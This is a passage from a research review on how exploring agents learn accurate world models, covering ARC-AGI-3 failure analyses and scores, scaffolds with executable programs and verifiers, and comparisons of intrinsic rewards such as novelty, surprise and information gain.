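ARC-AGI-3 has no equivalence queries, so an agent there must find its own counterexamples. On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published a study of 160 replays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the held-back games. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* names three types of failure:

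- *A correct local observation built into a wrong general model.* This was the most common. In one game the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. By its sixth action Opus 4.7 had seen both that one key turns the container and that another applies the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.
- *A theory borrowed from a familiar game.* GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout and spent actions testing features it did not have.
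- *A level won without learning its rule.* Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleports its character. The second level required the real rule, which involves pushing shapes into matching targets, and the run never recovered.

The third failure resembles pulling the lever while holding the key, because the plan worked under both the wrong theory and the right one.

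The two models also went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory early and act on it, so it had no rival theory to test against. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the right one, but did not commit to any or use experiments to decide between them. In a game about reflections, it named the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. This diagnosis relies on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which ARC Prize had to use a special mode to obtain for GPT-5.5.

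### The scores since then

Those replays describe models that newer ones have overtaken. Lehmann and colleagues list the best verified scores in ARC Prize's standard set-up, on 55 of the held-back games:

| Model | Released by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
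| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% |

Scores are higher still in the second set-up, which keeps a model's internal reasoning from one request to the next. On ARC Prize's official list, which runs to 20 November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%. Other recent models score much lower, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

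Keeping earlier reasoning mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score in the standard one. The agents in the automaton study also lost their reasoning at every step, so some of their wasted queries may have come from forgetting.

GPT-6 Astra finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person, and used 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent that needs so few actions cannot be using many of them on useless tests, unlike Rudakov and colleagues' graph player, which tries everything. When ARC Prize let it run code, GPT-6 Astra also wrote its own checks. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

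### Adding a program and a verifier

Before models chose informative tests unprompted, researchers built such testing into the software around them. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a Python model of each game. A verifier replays all past actions through the program and reports any picture the program gets wrong. A second tool carries out plans one action at a time and stops when the game departs from the prediction, so every planned action also tests the model. On the 25 public games, the agent scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5 and 41.29% with GPT-5.4.

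In *Workspace Optimization*, Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues (2026) divided the work among six roles, one of which proposes actions only to gain information while the model is still poor. Their system scored 38.4% on the same games, using 31% fewer actions than an earlier agent that scored 36%. Because this compares whole systems, it does not show how much the probing role contributed.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (July 2026), Rodionov compared four versions of his own agent. The first kept only a written description of the game, though it could still run short scripts. The second also had to maintain a program. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth added the verifier and a fixed layout for the code. The table gives the efficiency score (RHAE, out of 100) on the public games. The GPT-5.6 Sol runs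 used a later release of the software and only two of the versions.

| Model and reasoning effort | Written notes | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
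| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

Requiring a program did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both settings, probably because maintaining the code took effort away from the game. The verified version did best in every comparison, but in the four main settings it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as written notes. Using a better language model usually helped more than any of these additions. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels with written notes alone, in 10,111 actions, compared with 7,758 for the verified version and 17,135 for the human baseline.

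Each figure comes from one run per game, and single runs can go badly wrong. In one game the verified version scored 4.76 with GPT-5.5, while two of the simpler versions scored above 90. In a run that Rodionov excluded because a reboot had interrupted the batch, the agent spent 1,008 actions on a level that people finish in 61. He then added a prompt that tells agents to look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis when they keep failing a level. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8 to 82.0, although he had also made the game software faster.

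### An accurate simulator that plays worse

Lehmann and colleagues' system, Tycho, lets the agent decide whether a program is worth building. They tested four arrangements with Claude Opus 4.8. The last column shows how often the program, when it ran, correctly predicted the next picture before the agent acted. A prediction with even one wrong cell counts as a failure.

| Arrangement | Efficiency score | Correct predictions |
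|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.07 | – |
| The agent may write a program itself | 85.36 | 13.9% |
| The agent may ask a helper to write it | 88.49 | 16.2% |
| A helper repairs the program after every failed check | 83.07 | 88.1% |

The most accurate programs did not lead to the best play. Automatic repair used much of the budget, and five of the games that used it reached the limit on language-model calls. An agent can also have an accurate simulator without knowing the goal. In one game, the agent with a helper had a program that reproduced every move it had seen, but the agent was wrong about what counted as winning. It spent 314 actions on goals it had invented and finished no levels.

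The first row of the table suggests that much of the benefit of scaffolding comes from a good memory, although the comparison is not controlled. The same language model scored 4.79 on these games in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 79.07 in Tycho without a program, which gave it a complete record of past play, lasting notes and the ability to run code. OPINE-World reached about the same score as Tycho without a program, using the same model and a table of effects.

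In one run, an agent's program led it to a well-chosen test. In the sixth level of ka59, GPT-5.6 Sol had assumed that pistons always extend downwards. It searched all 6,888 states that its program could reach and found no way to win, which showed that the program was wrong without the agent using any actions to test it. The agent then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface it is fixed to. The first action of its new plan showed which way the pistons pointed. The agent noted that it had still not seen a piston carry a piece upwards, and the twelfth action tested that. Both predictions held, and it finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

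In November 2026 Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models, running each arrangement three times. Every arrangement now scored between 98.68 and 100, so clear differences remained only in the number of actions and the cost. The table gives averages per run through all 25 games.

| Model | Actions, no program | Actions, automatic repair | Cost, no program | Cost, automatic repair |
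|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

The two GPT-6.2 models built and used programs whenever they had the option, but the Claude models almost never did. A program saved the Claude models actions only when the software imposed its use. Fable 5.2 then took 12 to 14% fewer actions and Opus 5.5 about 6% fewer, at roughly three times the cost.

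The shortest known route through all the games takes 5,499 actions. GPT-6.2 Astra with automatic repair needed about 14% more than a player who already knew every rule and took that route, which is a small increase for learning 25 games. However, all four models were released after the public games, and their training data may have included the games. The agent also tested more than the extra actions suggest, because a test on the way to the goal, as in ka59, adds no actions.

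## Which signal gives the more accurate model?

A few studies compare exploration signals by the resulting model or evidence, but the same model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Most studies of intrinsic reward instead report rooms visited and points scored. Neither these results nor an efficiency score on ARC-AGI-3 shows which way of exploring teaches an agent most about the dynamics.

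### One model, several grades

Suppose the lever in the lever room works only for an agent that holds the key, and the agent's model leaves out the key. Three tests of this model give different results. The first compares the model with the true dynamics for every action and finds it wrong about one action in four. The second uses 1,000 transitions recorded while an agent fetched the key and collected the prize. If exactly one of those is a pull without the key, the model scores 99.9%. The third gives an agent that uses the model a new task. The agent succeeds if it starts with the key, but if it starts without the key, it pulls the lever and the door stays shut.

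Testing on held-out transitions favours accuracy on whatever the recording contains, so Seo and colleagues tested Alice with balanced accuracy. Testing on later tasks favours accuracy on whatever those tasks require. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how large this second effect can be. Their agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six matter for the task. The researchers added noise to a perfect model's predictions, sometimes mostly to the six useful numbers and sometimes only to the others. Two models with almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, reached the goal in 97% and 37% of attempts. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, but it was −0.84 for the error on the useful numbers alone. The planner used only those six numbers, so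 errors in the others could not affect its success. Those errors can matter when the task changes. In a second task, one of the previously irrelevant numbers, a colour, determined which of two goals was safe.

A model's one-step error can also be a poor measure of how useful the model is for planning many steps ahead. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares versions of a world model that learns from images. The table gives each version's one-step error, where 1 is the error of assuming that nothing moves, and its success in reaching distant goals.

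| One-step error | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|
| 0.116 | 13 of 50 |
| 0.410 | 7 of 50 |
| 0.829 | 40 of 50 |

The least accurate predictor was by far the best planner. According to *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), accuracy did predict success when the goals were near. The versions also differed in how many past images they used, so prediction error may not explain the difference in planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues had already described the general problem of training a model to predict one step ahead and hoping it will be good for control in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

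Task success can also make a model look better than it is. An agent that replans after every action can recover from bad choices, so *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) recommends also reporting success without replanning.

The error against the true probabilities avoids these complications because it needs neither a planner nor a recording. However, researchers can compute it only when they know the dynamics, and it counts every state and action equally, including those that no task will involve.

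### Six rewards in generated mazes

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, used this measure in the broadest comparison of the signals. They wrote a program that generates environments. It builds a maze of connected states, expands some of them into square rooms, and gives each room one of four properties:

- In a *neutral* room, moves work normally.
- A *sink* room has extra one-way connections leading into it, so the agent keeps ending up there.
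- A *source* room has extra one-way connections leading out of it to distant places, so it offers many more actions.
- In a *stochastic* room, every move takes the agent to a random neighbouring state.

The main environments had 100 states, with 64 in four rooms and 36 in corridors. The agent's model is a table of counts. If the agent has taken action a in state s C times, and this led to s′ on C′ of those occasions, the model gives s′ the probability

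(C′ + 1/100) / (C + 1).

Before the first try, every state has a probability of 1/100. One observation raises the probability of the observed state to 0.505, and ten identical ones raise it to 0.91. After each step the agent uses these probabilities to recalculate the long-run value of its actions, so it can plan to reach an action it has never tried.

Each agent sought one of six rewards:

- *Novelty* is high for states the agent has rarely visited.
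- *Surprise* is high for transitions to which the table gave a low probability.
- *Information gain* is the KL divergence between the table's predictions before and after the transition.
- *Empowerment* is high in states where the agent's actions have many different and predictable results.
- The *maximum occupancy principle* adds a reward for varied action choices to the reward for surprise.
- *Successor-predecessor exploration* is high for states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

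Gruaz and colleagues measured how many states each agent had failed to find, the error of its table against the true probabilities, and how unevenly it had visited the states. Each result is an average over 50 generated environments and 2,000 steps.

Surprise and information gain led to the most accurate tables, and novelty led to the most even visits. This fits how the rewards work. Trying an action for the first time gives 6.6 bits of surprise and 0.93 bits of information gain, whatever the result. Seeing the same result a second time gives 0.99 and 0.08 bits. Both rewards therefore lead the agent to try everything once, which is what an accurate table requires. A novelty-seeking agent would rather go to a state it knows it has rarely visited than test an untried action in a familiar one.

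Surprise did much better here than in the noisy-television experiments. A move in the stochastic room always gives about 2 bits of surprise, less than the 6.6 bits from an untried action, so the agent tests its other options before settling in that room. It eventually stays there, and its visits then become very uneven.

To see whether the pattern was general, Gruaz and colleagues varied the number and size of the rooms and how often the corridors forked, which gave 135 classes of environment. On average, information gain was the best of the six rewards for both finding states and learning an accurate table, and novelty was the best for even visiting. The exceptions are instructive:

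- *Sinks.* Novelty found new states fastest in environments with a sink room. An agent that tests every action keeps taking the connections that lead back to the sink.
- *Long corridors.* When the states formed a single line, with 100 extra connections back to a small sink, novelty and successor-predecessor exploration were the best rewards. When the line became a branching tree, they were among the worst for finding states and for accuracy, because the agent followed one branch and left actions in the others untested.
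- *Sources.* Novelty gave a poor table in environments with a source room. Learning where all the connections lead takes many visits to the same few states, which a novelty-seeking agent avoids.

They then combined the two best signals,

reward = α · information gain + (1 − α) · novelty,

with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the combined reward almost always came close to the best single reward on every objective, and it sometimes beat it. It also helped in a test of later tasks. After 2,000 steps without a task, the researchers placed a reward somewhere and told the agent where it was. Agents that had sought information gain reached it fastest. If the researchers did not reveal the location, novelty-seeking agents were fastest, since they were still visiting every part of the maze. The combination with α at 0.75 was close to the best in both cases.

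Along a random agent's path, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, yet agents that pursued these signals ended up in different places. So comparing two signals' scores on a fixed set of transitions is a poor way to predict what data agents would collect by pursuing them.

For each combination of reward, objective and class of environment, Gruaz and colleagues tuned how strictly the agent followed its values, which an agent in an unknown environment could not do. The agents also had perfect memory and planned efficiently. This isolates the effect of the reward but makes the results a best case for every reward tested.

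Bhaskara and Wang found that visit counts were a much worse guide than random movement on their half-noisy grid. Their ranking of the middle methods is less certain, because random network distillation on the agent's position beat random movement on average but did worse in three of the five runs. They did not test disagreement, because it needs several models.

### Judging the evidence instead of the model

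A table's error depends on how the agent turns experience into predictions as well as on the experience itself. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, by Scott Viteri and colleagues at Stanford University, removes the learner from the comparison and asks which policy collects better evidence. It begins with a set of possible worlds, each of which is a complete rule for how the environment responds to actions. To compare policy A with policy B:

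1. Run A from the start and keep its history of actions and observations.
2. Look for a conversion rule that turns this history into an imitation of the one B would have produced in the same world. The rule may use chance, but it does not know which world is the true one.
3. Measure the error of the imitation in the world where it is worst.

A explores at least as well as B if, for any fixed stretch of B's history, letting A collect data for longer can bring the error as close to zero as desired. A is strictly better if B does not also explore at least as well as A.

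In the lever room, the possible worlds are H1 and H2. An agent that has pulled the lever without the key knows the rule, so it can faithfully imitate anything another agent would have seen, including tile crossings and random screen patterns. An agent that has only watched the screen cannot imitate the result of that pull. If it generates "the door opens" with probability p, its error is 1 − p under H1 and p under H2, so its worst-case error is at least 1/2.

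### The alarm and the flickering display

Viteri and colleagues use the criterion to examine policies that maximise an intrinsic reward perfectly, so any failure comes from the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that has a one-half chance of never ringing. Otherwise it rings once, at a time the agent cannot know in advance. At the start the agent chooses permanently between two modes. *Inspection* reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display stays dark. *Play* keeps the display running with digits and colours, and the colours change at random in a way the agent already understands. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

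An agent that inspects can imitate everything an agent in play mode would see, because it knows how the display behaves. An agent that skips inspection can never make up for it. However long the alarm has been silent, it could still ring later, so its imitation of the inspection has an error of 1/2. Several rewards favour play all the same:

- *Counts.* The running display shows more labels than the dark one, so if the agent adds up its count bonus over 64 steps or more, the best policy always skips inspection.
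- *Surprise.* In the first three steps the agent expects 2.5 bits of surprise if it inspects and 3.8 bits if it plays. From then on, each look at the running display adds another bit, and the dark display adds none.
- *Empowerment.* In play mode the agent's buttons change the digits. This control is worth one bit at every display step, and the agent loses it by inspecting.

A separate example with three states shows that maximising the entropy of visited states, the objective of Hazan and colleagues, can also lead an agent to skip an informative test. The agent can either make a test that reveals an unknown rule or move to one of two states at random. Every policy that maximises the entropy makes the random move.

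Compression progress, Schmidhuber's version of learning progress, can fail to distinguish a fact about the world from a random digit. Suppose one of two buttons reveals an unknown fact as a 0 or a 1, the other produces a random 0 or 1, and the machine then repeats that digit forever. The two records look alike, so a compressor without information about which button is informative gives no basis for valuing one record above the other. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any such compressor, an optimal policy presses the useless button under at least one of the two ways of wiring the buttons.

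### Why some rewards for changing beliefs also fail

In the alarm example, rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs all favour inspection, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. They favour different choices in a second example, where the world is a string of four unknown bits and all 16 strings are equally likely. One action reveals the whole string at once. The other reveals three bits, one per step, and never reveals the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for each choice.

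| Reward for a change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the probabilities (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Squared changes in their square roots (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute changes in the probabilities | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last two rewards favour the action that reveals less. With the absolute change, each revealed bit halves the set of possible strings and so moves the probabilities by a total of exactly 1. Revealing everything at once moves them by 1.88, and no single step can move them by more than 2. The agent therefore gets more reward by learning the string one bit at a time. Information gain does not have this fault because the expected gains add up to the total drop in entropy, whatever the order. The Brier rewards add up in the same way.

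Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain, without discounting, always rewards a strictly better explorer when the set of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability. If some policy can learn everything that can be learned from the environment, only such policies maximise the total. The proof uses the probability of the least probable world to limit how wrong an imitation can be in any world. For example, if every world has a probability of at least 10%, an imitation that is wrong by 1% on average cannot be wrong by more than 10% in any of them.

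The alarm has infinitely many possible delays, and an infinite set of worlds has no least probable member. Without discounting, every policy in this example eventually earns 2 bits, because an agent that listens for long enough becomes nearly certain whether the alarm will ring. The total is therefore the same whether or not the agent inspected. Discounting restores the preference for inspection here, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. With a discount of 0.9 per step, 4 bits in ten steps' time count as only 1.4, so 3 bits now are worth more.

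Gruaz and colleagues' reward has the same name as the quantity in the theorem, but it measures how much the table's predictions for one action change. The theorem concerns the agent's probabilities for whole worlds, so it does not explain their results.

### Twenty-two classes of small worlds

The proofs concern unlimited time, so Viteri and colleagues also computed the best policies for very short interactions. They used 22 classes of four or eight possible worlds, with two actions and two observations. In some classes the agent chose between noisy sensors, and in others chance determined the rules. They compared information gain, Brier, counts and random actions with two policies that directly minimise the imitation error, one on average and one in the worst case.

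One test used as fixed targets the three-step policies that the six methods had selected in each class. Each method then got up to five steps, and the table counts the classes in which its history could imitate all six policies with an error of at most 2%.

| Method | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the worst imitation error | 4 | 16 |
| Minimise the average imitation error | 4 | 14 |
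| Brier | 6 | 10 |
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
| Counts | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 4 |

Rewards for learning about the world gave more accurate models than counts, and counts did better than random actions. The case for minimising imitation error directly is weaker. With a stricter limit of 1%, minimising the average error did no better than the Brier reward at five steps. In another test, three-step policies had to imitate the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies. Minimising the average error beat the Brier reward in 18 classes and lost in two, but it lost in 15 classes to a policy that minimised the worst error while earning at least as much Brier reward. The researchers chose these analyses after inspecting the cases, and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins over the Brier reward.

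### When the agent also learns what counts as a state

In both comparisons so far, the agent is given its states or its possible worlds. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared an agent that knew its position on a grid with DreamerV3, which had to learn its own description of the state from images. The grid contained walls, deadly lava and slippery ice on which moves had random results.

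For the agent with a table, information gain led to the most thorough exploration, as it did in Gruaz and colleagues' mazes. It also led to many deaths, because the agent kept testing the ice and sliding into the lava. An agent that sought empowerment stayed in its starting state. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death.

Two of the signals behaved differently when they used learned descriptions. The novelty-seeking agent counted its visits to the internal states into which DreamerV3 sorts images. This sorting changes as the network trains, so DreamerV3 can assign a familiar place a new state, which then counts as new again. The agent could therefore earn rewards without going anywhere, and it saw the least varied images and took the least varied actions of all the agents.

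In an environment where walls moved at random, the agent rewarded for information gain watched the walls and rarely reached the goal, although information gain should in theory ignore such noise. Mantiuk and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart in practice. Their formula gives a more specific reason. With the table, the reward was the expected change in the agent's predictions, but with DreamerV3 it was the difference between the internal state the network predicted and the one it inferred after seeing the image. A randomly moved wall makes that difference large every time, even for a network that knows exactly how the walls behave, so the reward measures information about the current state and not about the dynamics.

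Mantiuk and colleagues then tested the pretrained agents on new layouts with a task reward. Novelty and information gain did best in deterministic environments, and empowerment did best in random ones. They did not report the models' error.

In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) also found that results depended on how the state was described. Counting states was the best of four methods on a small grid when the agent received a compact code for what it saw, but the method did much worse when the agent received images and had to count compressed versions of them. A reward for varied actions, which needs no description of the state, was more robust.

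### From tables to networks and programs

On small problems with known states, the evidence consistently suggests that signals tracking what the agent learns about the dynamics give better models or better evidence than visit counts do. Counts are most useful when it is hard to reach some states at all. But a tabular model differs from the other two kinds of model in ways that affect this ranking.

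A neural network generalises, so it can be more uncertain about an untried action in some states than in others. This should help a signal that measures the uncertainty correctly, but generalisation makes the uncertainty much harder to compute, and the substitute may measure something else, as in DreamerV3. Networks can also forget, unlike a table of counts, so an agent may need to revisit what it has learned. How well a signal works depends on planning too. Gruaz and colleagues' agents could compute the value of distant actions almost exactly, whereas Sekar and colleagues' disagreement reward was of little use without long-range planning. A signal that works well in a table can therefore work poorly in a network, even if its definition is the same.

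With a table, an agent learns the result of each action in each state separately. In the lever room, Gruaz and colleagues' information gain would therefore score a pull with the key and a pull without it equally, just as a count bonus does. This reward was the best in their mazes because no connection there could be deduced from another. A program contains rules that cover many states, so one counterexample can correct its predictions for all of them. An agent that uses a program as its model has more to gain from comparing hypotheses, and less from trying everything once, than the mazes suggest.

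The existing experiments on written models do not show which signal gives the more accurate model, because neither Seo and colleagues' ablations of Alice nor Levy and colleagues' comparison of rewards included information gain. Viteri and colleagues' criterion does apply to programs, since it depends only on the possible worlds, not on the form of the model. But someone has to list those worlds first, and if the lever depends on a lamp that is missing from all of them, a policy can fully satisfy the criterion and still miss the rule.
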